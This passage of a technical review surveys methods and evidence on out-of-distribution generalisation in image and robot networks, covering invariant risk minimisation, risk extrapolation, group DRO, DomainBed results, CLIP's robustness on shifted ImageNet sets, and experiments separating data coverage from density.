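The condition is hard to enforce, because checking it requires a separate minimisation for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

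minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Φ is the output of the whole network, w is a single number that multiplies it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A slope of zero means slightly scaling the output up or down would not reduce the error in that environment.

In the worked example, the slope for the pooled rule is +0.59 where σ² = 10 and −0.59 where σ² = 20. Scaling the predictions down in the first environment, or up in the second, would reduce the error there. The two slopes cancel in the pooled data, so least squares keeps the pooled rule. IRM squares the slopes before adding them, so they cannot cancel. Only two linear rules have a slope of zero in both environments. One is X₁ with a weight of 1. The other always predicts zero, and its larger errors rule it out. However, unless the penalty's weight λ is above about 41, the pooled rule still has a lower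 total of error and penalty than X₁ alone.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on the coloured digits that Pezeshki and colleagues later used. Colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, and the correlation was reversed in the test. ERM scored 87.4% in training but 17.1% in the test, while IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained on grey versions of the images scored 73.0% in the test, close to the 75% limit for predicting the label from shape alone. Two training environments were therefore enough for IRM to remove most of the reliance on colour.

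### Worst-case training and risk extrapolation

A simpler idea is to minimise the error in the worst environment instead of the average, which is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). In the worked example this makes matters worse, because DRO adopts the best weights for the harder environment, σ² = 20, and gives X₂ a weight of 0.95. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a DRO solution also meets the first-order conditions for minimising some weighted average of the errors in the training environments. If X₂ is the better predictor in all of them, no weighting will remove it. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) describes this as interpolating between environments when the task requires extrapolating beyond them.

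*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* changes DRO so that it does extrapolate. Its method, REx, allows environments to have negative weights. For m environments it minimises

(1 − mλ_min) × (largest Rₑ) + λ_min × Σₑ Rₑ

where λ_min is the lowest weight allowed. Setting λ_min to 0 gives ordinary DRO. With two environments and λ_min = −1, the worse environment has a weight of 2 and the better one a weight of −1. If a rule's error rises from 10% in one environment to 20% in the other, the formula projects a further rise of the same size, to 30%.

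The coloured digits show the difference. The table gives the error, or share of wrong answers, for a rule that uses only colour and one that uses only shape.

| | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Error where colour matches 90% of labels | 10% | 25% |
| Error where colour matches 80% of labels | 20% | 25% |
| Average error (ERM) | 15% | 25% |
| Worst error (DRO) | 20% | 25% |
| Extrapolated error (REx, λ_min = −1) | 30% | 25% |
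| Error in the test environment | 90% | 25% |

Unlike ERM and DRO, the extrapolated error favours shape over colour. A simpler variant, V-REx, adds a penalty on the variance of the errors across environments. Either version may raise the error in the easiest environment to bring it closer to the others.

A bad rule can also have equal errors across environments. In the worked example, X₁ alone has errors of 10 and 20 because Y is noisier in the second environment. The only linear rule with equal errors in both is X₂ with a weight of 1, so a strict enough version of REx would choose the unstable feature. The REx paper acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish a poor fit from noise in the data, and that IRM does better when some environments are inherently harder. REx does better when the mix of inputs also changes between environments.

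### Group DRO on Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues made DRO more useful by applying it to groups instead of environments. Their method, group DRO, minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

On Waterbirds, a background-only rule has a worst-group error of 100%, so group DRO would reject it. The colour rule has a worst-environment error of 20% because colour and label agree in most images in both of that task's environments. Group DRO therefore depends on someone identifying the misleading feature in advance and recording it for every training image.

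The new objective made little difference at first, because a network that fits every training image has a loss close to zero in all groups and so nearly minimises both objectives. The gains became large and consistent when Sagawa and colleagues kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by strongly penalising large weights or by stopping training early.

| Worst-group accuracy on test images | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | Blond hair, ERM | Blond hair, group DRO |
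|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to a perfect fit | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Average accuracy hardly fell, and on Waterbirds group DRO with the strong penalty averaged 96.6%, slightly more than ERM. For the language model that compared pairs of sentences, a stronger penalty on the weights did not help, but with early stopping, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.0% under ERM to 77.7% under group DRO.

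The last two rows are the best evidence for the third view. Both methods used the same images and the same type of restriction, and changing the objective, with the group labels it requires, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 63 and 79 points. With the strong penalty, the network could not fit all the training images, and ERM fit the smallest groups poorly. Even on the training images, its worst-group accuracy was only 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

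The first row shows the limits of this view. When a network can fit everything, the objective does little to determine which rule it learns, and the tendencies of the training procedure matter more. Small groups are also harder to generalise from. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. This adds about eight times as much to the loss of a group of 56 images as to that of a group of 3,498.

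### How many environments are enough

Group DRO needs labels for the misleading feature. IRM and REx need only a label for the environment each example came from, but they may need many environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model with some features whose relation to the label is fixed and others, the environmental features, whose relation to it varies across environments. They assumed unlimited examples from each environment, so small samples could not explain any failure.

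When the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM recovers the stable ones only if there are more training environments than environmental features. With too few environments, some rule that uses environmental features satisfies IRM's condition with lower error than the stable rule, so IRM selects it.

For example, suppose two cues have equal noise. In one environment, the first cue shifts by 1 in the direction of the label and the second by 2. In the other, the shifts are 2 and 1. Neither cue is stable, but their sum shifts by 3 in both environments, so the best classifier for the sum is the same in both. IRM would accept the sum as stable, although both cues could reverse in a new hospital. A third environment with a different total shift would show that the sum is unstable, but if there were three cues, another combination could pass in all three environments.

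Medical images could easily contain hundreds of environmental features, but the pneumonia networks described earlier learned from only two sources. Arjovsky and colleagues had already derived a requirement that grows in a similar way. They called it pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They suggested that in some problems no accidental combination matches across environments. The coloured digits support this, but they are an unusually easy case because they have one obvious cue.

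Rosenfeld and colleagues found a more serious difficulty for nonlinear networks. They constructed a rule that acts as the stable rule near the training environments and as the ERM rule everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, it can match the stable rule on all but about four in a million training examples, so its IRM penalty is almost the same as the stable rule's. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like the ERM rule on almost every input, and it is nearly always wrong if the correlations there are strongly reversed.

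The proof shows that such a rule exists and does well on IRM's objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. Even so, the objective cannot exclude the rule unless the training environments roughly cover the conditions of use. This is the first view's coverage problem, applied to environments instead of images. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that with such coverage, ERM or DRO should do just as well as IRM, and they extend their results to REx and similar methods.

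*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version of IRM can also miss natural invariances, even in very simple problems like those that motivated the method, and can then generalise worse than ERM.

### DomainBed

The most influential practical objection came from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the researchers who had proposed IRM. They suspected that inconsistent experiments had made new methods look better than they were, and built DomainBed, a common testbed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing settings. When they implemented ERM carefully, it matched the best results then available across all the datasets.

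Later measurements on DomainBed look similar. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports average accuracies across five DomainBed image collections of 63.3% for ERM, 61.6% for IRM and about 61% for group DRO. IRM beat ERM by 1.0 and 1.5 points on two collections but trailed it by 7 points on a third, DomainNet.

The way developers choose settings may explain part of this. Each method has settings such as λ, which developers usually choose by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. On the held-out coloured digits, the colour rule is 85% accurate and the shape rule 75%, so this procedure would reject the settings that make IRM work. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a method for choosing its settings is incomplete. This seems fair, because a developer preparing for an unknown hospital has no images from it to tune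 on.

### What a tie with ERM means

ERM can match its alternatives and still be inadequate, because all the methods may be failing. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) compares ERM with 13 alternatives in three environments whose correlations match those of the coloured digits. When the correlation reversed in the test environment, ERM scored 21.1%, IRM 21.5%, group DRO 21.2% and V-REx 20.3%. The best of the 14 methods scored 27.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The paper's own method scored 59.9%, so the failure was avoidable. The choice of settings is a likely reason that IRM scored far below the 66.9% in its original experiment.

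Some benchmarks may also lack the failure that these methods address. A test of IRM is informative only if an unstable correlation helps prediction in the training environments and harms it in the test. DomainBed includes rotated digits, on which ERM scores 98.0%, so no other method could improve much on it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* notes that if only the mix of inputs changes, and the right answer for each input stays the same, we should not expect methods such as IRM to beat ERM. Moving from photographs to sketches changes how objects look but does not necessarily reverse any correlation. This argument defends IRM but somewhat weakens the third view, because it also implies that several of the standard tests lack the failure.

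Arjovsky says that no method can be expected to improve on ERM if the new environments come from the same source as the training environments, only average performance matters, and the developer knows nothing else about the problem. He also concedes that the objective only partly explains the shortcut in the cow example. The animal's shape always predicts the label, while grass does so only 80% to 90% of the time, so with unlimited data ERM would use the shape. The shortcut arises because the data are limited and the network is overparameterised, meaning it has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly.

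The objective is more clearly at fault when the unstable feature is the better predictor, as in the worked example and the coloured digits. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest this is less likely when people label pictures by looking at them, because the picture determines the label in much the same way everywhere. It is more likely when the label comes from another source, such as when an X-ray is labelled with a biopsy result.

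Another explanation for the tie is that the penalties themselves are harmful. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes that adding a penalty to the average error raises that error, which harms performance in both old and new environments. It suggests minimising the penalty only among solutions that already minimise the average error. This could help when many rules fit the training data equally well, as in Waterbirds, but not in the worked example, where the only rule that minimises average error relies on X₂, so any stable rule must do worse in training.

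### A comparison of corrections in 2026

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares group DRO with four other corrections when very few examples contradict the shortcut. It does not test IRM or REx. The researchers trained 18-layer image networks with ERM, then applied each correction to the same networks. The shortcuts included background brightness, the boldness of a watermark, a person's gender and the colour cast of tissue images from different hospitals.

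In eight of the nine settings, the networks had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and each minority group had only 8 of the training images and 2 of the validation images. The ninth used a somewhat larger collection of microscope images of ovarian follicles. The table gives averages of the study's test-image results over all nine settings.

| Correction | What it does | Accuracy averaged over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
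|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high loss | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue from the network's internal features | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to the cue | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) | Adds edited images with checked labels | 84.1% | 63.4% |

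CFKD had the highest group-averaged accuracy in six of the nine settings. It edits an image until the network's prediction changes, then asks a teacher whether the class has really changed. If the network now predicts a smile only because the watermark is bolder, the teacher says no, and CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. This produces new examples that contradict the shortcut, whereas group DRO can only put more weight on the eight already in the training data.

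The ranking probably exaggerates CFKD's advantage. CFKD's teacher should be a human expert, but in these tests it was a second network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also appears to have helped develop CFKD. Group DRO and deep feature reweighting were at a disadvantage because most of the networks had already fitted their few minority images and had little left to learn from them. Developers normally use group DRO from the start of training, and the inventors of deep feature reweighting recommend keeping back images for it that the network has not trained on.

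All the methods except CFKD also require a group label for each image. The researchers tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced each network's decisions. They obtained usable groups in only five of the nine settings, and even in those, only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group belonged in it.

Choosing the settings was unreliable even with correct group labels, because two validation images cannot represent a minority group. The problem also affected the larger follicle collection, where the version of P-ClArC with the best validation score reached 76.6% on the test images, while another version that differed in one setting would have reached 81.1%.

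## Fourth view: broad enough data removes the failure

CFKD, the correction with the best results in that comparison, adds new images to the training data. On the fourth view, developers should do this on a far larger scale, because shortcuts come from narrow collections, such as ImageNet or the X-rays of two hospitals, and ordinary training on broad enough data will remove them. If the training pictures show cows on beaches, in barns and in cartoons, grass no longer predicts cows very well. Developers don't have to change the objective or identify the misleading features in advance.

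The strongest evidence comes from CLIP, an image-recognition model that OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained them on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the web. It used a contrastive loss, which falls when an image's numbers move closer to those for its own text and further from those for other texts.

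To classify a picture, a developer writes a phrase for each possible label, such as "a photo of a cow", and CLIP chooses the label whose phrase is closest to the picture. CLIP can therefore sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes without training on ImageNet's labels. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

### CLIP on shifted versions of ImageNet

Several test sets keep ImageNet's classes but change the pictures:

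- ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs.
- ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds, at unusual angles and from unusual viewpoints.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that a standard 50-layer network misclassified.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.
- ImageNet-R contains art, patterns and other renditions of 200 of the classes.

OpenAI tested CLIP on these five sets and two collections of video frames. A 101-layer network trained on ImageNet makes five times as many mistakes on these seven sets as on the ordinary ImageNet test. CLIP reduced the gap in accuracy between the ordinary test and these seven sets by up to 75%.

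Comparing such gaps fairly takes care, because models with higher accuracy on the ordinary test usually do better on shifted images too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

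Their solution is a measure called effective robustness. They took 78 standard ImageNet models and converted each accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, a straight line predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy very well, and for ImageNetV2 the fit is almost perfect. If β(a) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy a, then

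effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, 86 of which used a technique intended to make them robust. Only training on more diverse data improved effective robustness on several natural shifts (those that use unmodified images). The best of these models gained only 1.1 to 2.1 points on the tests that used newly collected images. A large dataset did not guarantee a gain. One network trained on Google's collection of 300 million images gained 1.1 points, but another scored 0.2 points below the line.

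CLIP's gains were much larger. Standard ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, and CLIP lost about 6.

### Tracing the gain to the training data

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, any of which could have made it robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

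| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Earlier studies trained models on random subsets of a dataset | None, although accuracy changed |
| Captions in training | Captions or class labels for the same images | None |
| Sentences used for classification | More than a hundred experiments with different wordings | None beyond what lower accuracy explains |
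| Contrastive loss | Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
| Source of the images | ImageNet or a broader collection from Flickr | Large |

To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained a CLIP model on the images with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with their class labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the two had roughly the same accuracy on the shifted sets, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's models. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise reports that CLIP models trained on these captioned images typically lose more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets.

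Fang and colleagues then tried to get the robustness without training on text. They started with a network trained on 14.8 million Flickr images alone. They searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, which gave labels for 1.7 million of the images, and trained the network further on those labels. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average across the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the Flickr images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The captions had therefore helped mainly by making it easy to assemble a broad dataset, since nobody had to label the images by hand.

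This is good evidence that the choice of images produced the gain. Fang and colleagues attribute it specifically to diversity, but their experiments support that less directly, because ImageNet and the Flickr collection differ in many respects and the researchers did not vary diversity alone.

OpenAI had also found that narrow data could undo much of the benefit. When its researchers fitted a new final classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images, accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%. Accuracy also rose on ImageNetV2, whose pictures were collected in the same way as ImageNet's, but it fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. The researchers suggested that the new classifier might be relying on spurious correlations.

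### Early signs of a limit

OpenAI's paper also reports a case in which broad data did not help. CLIP was good at reading digitally rendered text, which is common on the web. But it scored only 88% on MNIST's handwritten digits, less than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. The researchers searched CLIP's training data and found almost no similar images. The comparison slightly favours the classifier, which was trained on MNIST, but reading digits is an easy task for a model that reads printed text. The researchers concluded that CLIP still generalised poorly to data that were truly out-of-distribution for it.

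*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found a similar pattern on a wider set of tests. CLIP was more robust than standard ImageNet models to natural shifts, but generally not to the other changes in the benchmark.

The shifted ImageNet sets contain pictures chosen to differ from those in ImageNet. CLIP's 400 million training images came from the web and include sketches, paintings and objects at odd angles, so a test that is OOD for an ImageNet model may be in-distribution for CLIP.

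### Removing the images closest to the test

The simplest version of this suspicion is that CLIP had trained on copies of the test images. OpenAI looked for duplicates in 35 test datasets and found that a typical one shared about 2% of its images with the training data. The overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Near copies of test images in the training data could also help, and Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem From High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this by removing them. They reduced LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web, to about 200 million images by deleting repetitive ones. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing the numbers that a trained CLIP network assigned to them. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the test sketches with no close match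 in LAION, and up to 69% of those with a near-exact match.

The researchers then pruned LAION so that its images were no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet's are. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. This removed 8.3 million images. They added ImageNet's training images to the data and trained CLIP from scratch, both with and without the deleted images.

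| Training data | Ordinary ImageNet test | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| With images close to the test sketches removed | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| With images close to any of six test sets removed | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Accuracy on sketches fell by only 5.4 points. The trend for ImageNet models predicts about 14% accuracy on sketches for a model that scores 68.3% on the ordinary test, so the network's effective robustness, meaning its accuracy above that prediction, was still about 31 points. Near copies of the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

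ObjectNet is perhaps better evidence for the fourth view. By the same measure, LAION was not noticeably closer to ObjectNet's photographs than ImageNet was, and removing the closest images hardly changed accuracy. Yet CLIP is also more robust than ImageNet models on ObjectNet. A few very similar training images cannot explain that, although many moderately similar ones might.

### Removing a whole style

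If a test image is a sketch of a dog, deleting its near copies still leaves many other sketches in the training data, such as those of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged in the 2023 paper that they had not measured performance on an unfamiliar style, because that would require a reliable way to identify every image in that style.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes such a filter. The researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images had fine, realistic texture, while renditions, such as drawings, paintings and cartoons, had flat or simplified texture. Collages, images of mainly text and other unclear cases were labelled ambiguous. The researchers then trained a classifier on 13,000 of the labelled images and used it to sort the full collection.

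Since a few million missed drawings could spoil the experiment, the researchers made the filter strict. They accepted an image as natural only if the classifier's confidence was above a threshold, set so that 98% of the images accepted in a validation sample were natural. This discarded more than half of the genuine photographs but still left 57 million images, a dataset they called LAION-Natural. They used a similar filter to collect 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two styles.

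They trained CLIP from scratch on four datasets of the same size.

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only (LAION-Natural) | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

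Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The strict filter had also removed all the ambiguous images, which might have contributed to the fall. But training on the datasets with 13 or 16 million renditions restored the lost accuracy, and those datasets contained no ambiguous images either, apart from the filter's errors.

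The true effect may be somewhat larger than the table shows, because LAION-Natural may contain up to about 3 million images that are not natural. In a separate test sample, only 95% of the images the filter accepted were natural. The researchers also repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 45 million images. At every size, the network trained on photographs was about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as the one trained on a random selection of images. Larger training sets improved both networks but did not close the gap.

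Mayilvahanan and colleagues use the term "domain contamination" for the presence of a test's style in the training data. This contamination also explains why removing near copies had so little effect in the 2023 experiment. By the strict filter's count, at least 7.9% of the LAION images were renditions before the removal and at least 6.4% were afterwards, so the network still had millions of drawings to learn from. It could combine what it learned from them and from photographs of other objects.

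Results from LAION-Natural also partly support the fourth view. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which are mostly photographs, the network trained on LAION-Natural was as robust as those trained on unfiltered LAION. Its 17.8% accuracy on renditions is far above chance, and networks that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Broad data in one style therefore helps somewhat with another. It is still unclear whether the robustness to odd viewpoints in ObjectNet extends to viewpoints missing from the training data, because no one has filtered unusual viewpoints out of LAION as Mayilvahanan and colleagues filtered out drawings.

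### Separating coverage from density

A web collection has more kinds of image than ImageNet and more images of each kind, so it differs in both coverage and density. Coverage is the share of relevant values, or combinations of values, that appear at least once in training, and density is the number of examples of each value or combination that appears. Researchers can vary coverage and density separately only if they control exactly what goes into the training set, so the best experiments use artificial images.

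In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained a 50-layer image network to name two properties of each picture, such as the colour and identity of a digit. With n values of each property, there are n² combinations. Each value appeared in only k combinations during training, and the test used the rest.

With n = 3 and k = 2, six of the nine combinations appeared in training. The network was almost perfect on these, but on the other three its accuracy at recognising digits dropped by about 78%. A likely reason is that each colour never occurred with one of the digits in training, so a network could lower its training loss by treating the colour as evidence against that digit. In the test, that digit was always the correct answer. In each dataset, accuracy on at least one property fell by much less, between 3% and 17%.

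Using four times as many images hardly helped. With n = 3 and k = 1, accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. However, this test was bound to favour coverage. When k = 1, each colour occurs with exactly one digit, so no number of such images could show which property is which. The stars-and-moons data had the same problem, because each quarter of the canvas occurred with one shape.

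Adding combinations did help:

- With fewer than about 10% of combinations in training, accuracy on unseen ones was close to chance.
- With 25% to 75%, it was between 60% and 80%.
- Above 75%, it exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.

These scores are optimistic, because the researchers deliberately used the test set to choose the best moment to stop training.

Uselis and colleagues also found that the features inside the networks changed as coverage increased. At high coverage they were close to linearly factored, which means that the features of a combination are the sum of one part for each property:

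features(red square) = features(red) + features(square)

A few combinations then determine the others. For example, adding the features of a blue circle to those of a red square and subtracting those of a red circle gives the features of a blue square. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the features are perfectly factored and the parts are sufficiently independent, a linear classifier trained on two combinations per value can get every other combination right. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100.

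However, networks trained from scratch developed this structure only after training on most of the combinations. Pretraining on other data might avoid this requirement. CLIP and other pretrained networks did better than networks trained from scratch, but their features were only partly factored, and they too improved with more combinations. Even LAION's 400 million images include few or no examples of many plausible pairings, such as a melted apple.

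### Generating shapes outside the training range

Classification tests show only whether a network picks the right label. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had networks generate images instead, so that they could measure how wrong each answer was. The networks were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Each model also received a number or label that specified the picture, such as the radius of a circle.

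In one experiment, the 10,000 training images showed circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. A drawing counted as correct if it overlapped the requested circle by at least 90%, which allows an error of about 5% in the radius.

| Requested radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training values (5, 6, … 20) | 100% |
| Between training values (5.5, 6.5, … 19.5) | 96.8% |
| Beyond the training range (1 to 4 and 21 to 30) | 51.5% |

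The 51.5% is an average over a sharp change. All three training runs succeeded up to a radius of 24 and failed from 27 upwards. Drawing the nearest size they had learned would have scored 7.1%, so the models were doing more than that. But they succeeded only a few pixels beyond the sizes they had learned, and the limit depended on the training data. A model trained on radii from 9 to 16 succeeded from 5 to 18.

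A density experiment increased the number of images from 10,000 to 80,000 while keeping the range and the amount of training about the same. On a narrower test, with radii up to 25, accuracy was 77.6% with 10,000 images and 80.4% with 80,000, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The result was the same for the position, rotation and number of objects. Unlike the k = 1 experiment, this one left room for improvement, because a model that had learned what the number meant could have drawn larger circles.

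In the rotation task, the training data did little to determine how models performed outside their range. Ten models were trained on the same arrows, at angles from 45° to 315°. All ten were perfect on unseen angles within that range, but outside it four scored at least 99.9% and the other six scored between 32% and 63%. The models also depended on receiving the radius as a number. When the researchers replaced it with a sentence encoded by CLIP, accuracy on values between those used in training fell from 96.8% to 13.3% in a single run.

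The clearest comparison of coverage with density used four shapes in eight colours, with about 15,000 images in every training set.

| Combinations in training | Images per combination | Both shape and colour correct on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 32 | about 1,900 | 38.4% |
| 16 of 32 | about 940 | 89.6% |
| 24 of 32 | about 625 | 100% |

Accuracy rose with coverage even though the number of images per combination fell by two thirds. In a related experiment with 5,000 to 15,000 images, increasing the number per combination did not consistently improve accuracy. Results with few combinations varied widely between runs, so the 38.4% figure is rough.

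Accuracy on unseen combinations depended on how many colours each shape appeared with, as well as on the percentage of combinations covered. It was near 40% when each shape appeared with an average of two colours, between 59% and 100% with four, and always 100% with six or more, even when those were only half of the possible colours.

Coverage helped most other pairs of properties too, although results for shape combined with number of objects stayed poor, largely because the models drew objects that touched. An unfamiliar value for one property could also cause errors in familiar properties. In a model trained on size, position, shape and colour, asking for a position outside the training range reduced shape accuracy from 100% to 32%, while the colour stayed correct. Testing one property at a time might therefore miss some of these errors.

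### Covering pairs of factors in robot tasks

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, asked how many combinations a developer needs to train on. Their simulated robot had to pick up one of four objects, put it into one of four containers and press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. They trained networks to imitate demonstrations of some of the tasks and tested the networks on the rest. The total number of demonstrations stayed the same, so adding tasks meant fewer demonstrations of each. Every object, container and button appeared at least once in training.

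| Tasks in training | Loss on training tasks | Loss on unseen tasks | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 23.9% |
| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82.3% |

The loss on the training tasks barely changed, so it gave no warning that the networks trained on fewer tasks would fail.

Networks tended to do better on unseen tasks when more of the tasks' pairs, such as the object with the container, had appeared in training. There are 48 such pairs, and each task contains three, so 16 well-chosen tasks can include every pair exactly once. A network trained on such a set succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 tasks. A network trained on all 64 tasks succeeded in 78.6% of attempts overall. Training on tasks that covered every pair therefore worked almost as well as training on all of them, and it required far fewer tasks than the count of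 full combinations in the first view would suggest.

The number of demonstrations per task also mattered. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 tasks worked better than spreading the same number of demonstrations over all 64. Once the chosen tasks included every pair, adding demonstrations of each task helped more than adding tasks. The difference shrank when there were more demonstrations in total.

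In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on only four of 64 tasks. In those four, the first object always went with the first container and the first button, and so on. The network learned these tasks well, but its success rate on the others was only 0.4%. After further training with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, this rate rose to 54.7%. The network had by then seen every task, but one trained from scratch on the same number of demonstrations did much worse. This suggests that the first network had learned the movements despite the poor coverage, and lacked only the ability to choose each one from the right part of the instruction.

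Covering pairs of factors will not always be enough, because some tasks depend on more than two factors at once. It also matters which pairs the data include. In a harder task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the second container. The correct first move therefore depended on both the first object and the second container. When the researchers kept 12 training tasks but included fewer of these pairs, the robot more often put both objects into the same container.

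### What this concedes to each view

The fourth view is right that broad data reduces the failure in practice. CLIP achieved large gains on shifted photographs with ordinary training, after specialised methods had achieved little on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet for years. In the controlled experiments, networks also handled combinations absent from their training data, so developers do not have to collect every case in advance.

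The first view better explains why broader data helps and where it stops helping. Performance improved when the data included the relevant style, value or pair, while more examples of what was already there usually did little. Outside that coverage, the gains were partial, as with drawings, or ended within a few pixels, as with circles. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in deciding what counts as "enough", because a developer can tell whether a dataset is broad enough only by knowing which factors will vary in use.

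The experiments also leave out imbalance between combinations, which coverage does not solve. Each experiment used equal numbers of examples for the combinations in its training set. Waterbirds also includes every combination, but it has so few waterbirds on land that the network still did badly on them. A web collection can be just as lopsided. If it contains a few cows on beaches among thousands on grass, the tendencies described in the second view would still favour relying on the grass.

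Broader data also cannot remove a correlation that holds in every source. OpenAI's researchers warned that CLIP could still exploit spurious correlations common to its training data and its tests. In chest X-rays, tubes are correlated with collapsed lungs because doctors use them to treat the condition. Adding X-rays from a thousand more hospitals would leave the tube as good a predictor as before, unless someone deliberately included enough X-rays of collapsed lungs taken before treatment.

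## Whether larger networks help, and whether they already contain the right features

Developers have enlarged their networks as well as their datasets. Extra parameters could help a network learn the shape of a cow as well as the grass, but they could also do harm by letting it memorise its few pictures of cows on beaches and rely on the grass for all the others. Researchers also disagree about what has gone wrong inside a network that relies on the grass. It may never have learned to recognise a cow properly, or it may have learned to do so but give that information too little weight in its last layer.

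### Networks can fit random labels

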